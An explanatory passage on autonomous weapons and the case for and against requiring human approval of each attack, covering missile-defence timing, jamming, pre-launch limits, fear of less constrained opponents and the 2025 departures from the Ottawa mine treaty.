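Speed is the best military reason not to require a person to approve each attack. If a ship's radar detects several missiles 15 km away, approaching at 300 metres per second, the crew has 50 seconds before impact. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the ship can engage at most five missiles, or only one if they fly three times as fast. This argument supports automatic defence in a small area against objects that move like missiles. It is much weaker when a munition has been circling over a road for an hour, although some targets, such as mobile rocket launchers, may leave within minutes.

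Armies disagree about how far to accommodate speed. In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, writes that armies may need to design autonomous systems to work at human speed. She also argues that human input during development cannot replace control by the user in a specific attack. Slowing the system could get the crew killed on a ship under missile attack. When a munition is searching a town, a two-minute delay might let a truck escape, but it might also give an officer time to notice that the truck is carrying children.

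Jamming can prevent human supervision and approval, which need a working communications link, but it does not affect a limited supply of fuel, a timer or a narrow target profile. The risk of jamming is therefore a reason to set stricter limits before launch, as well as a reason for armies to want more autonomy. Stricter limits also make a weapon less useful, since a munition restricted to tanks will not attack a truck carrying the tanks' ammunition.

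Armies also fear opponents who accept fewer limits. A country that requires human approval for strikes may miss targets that an enemy's autonomous drones would have hit. Existing law applies even if the enemy breaks it, so this fear cannot excuse an indiscriminate attack. But the fear can make governments reluctant to accept restrictions beyond existing law. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the Ottawa Treaty on mines, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined it.
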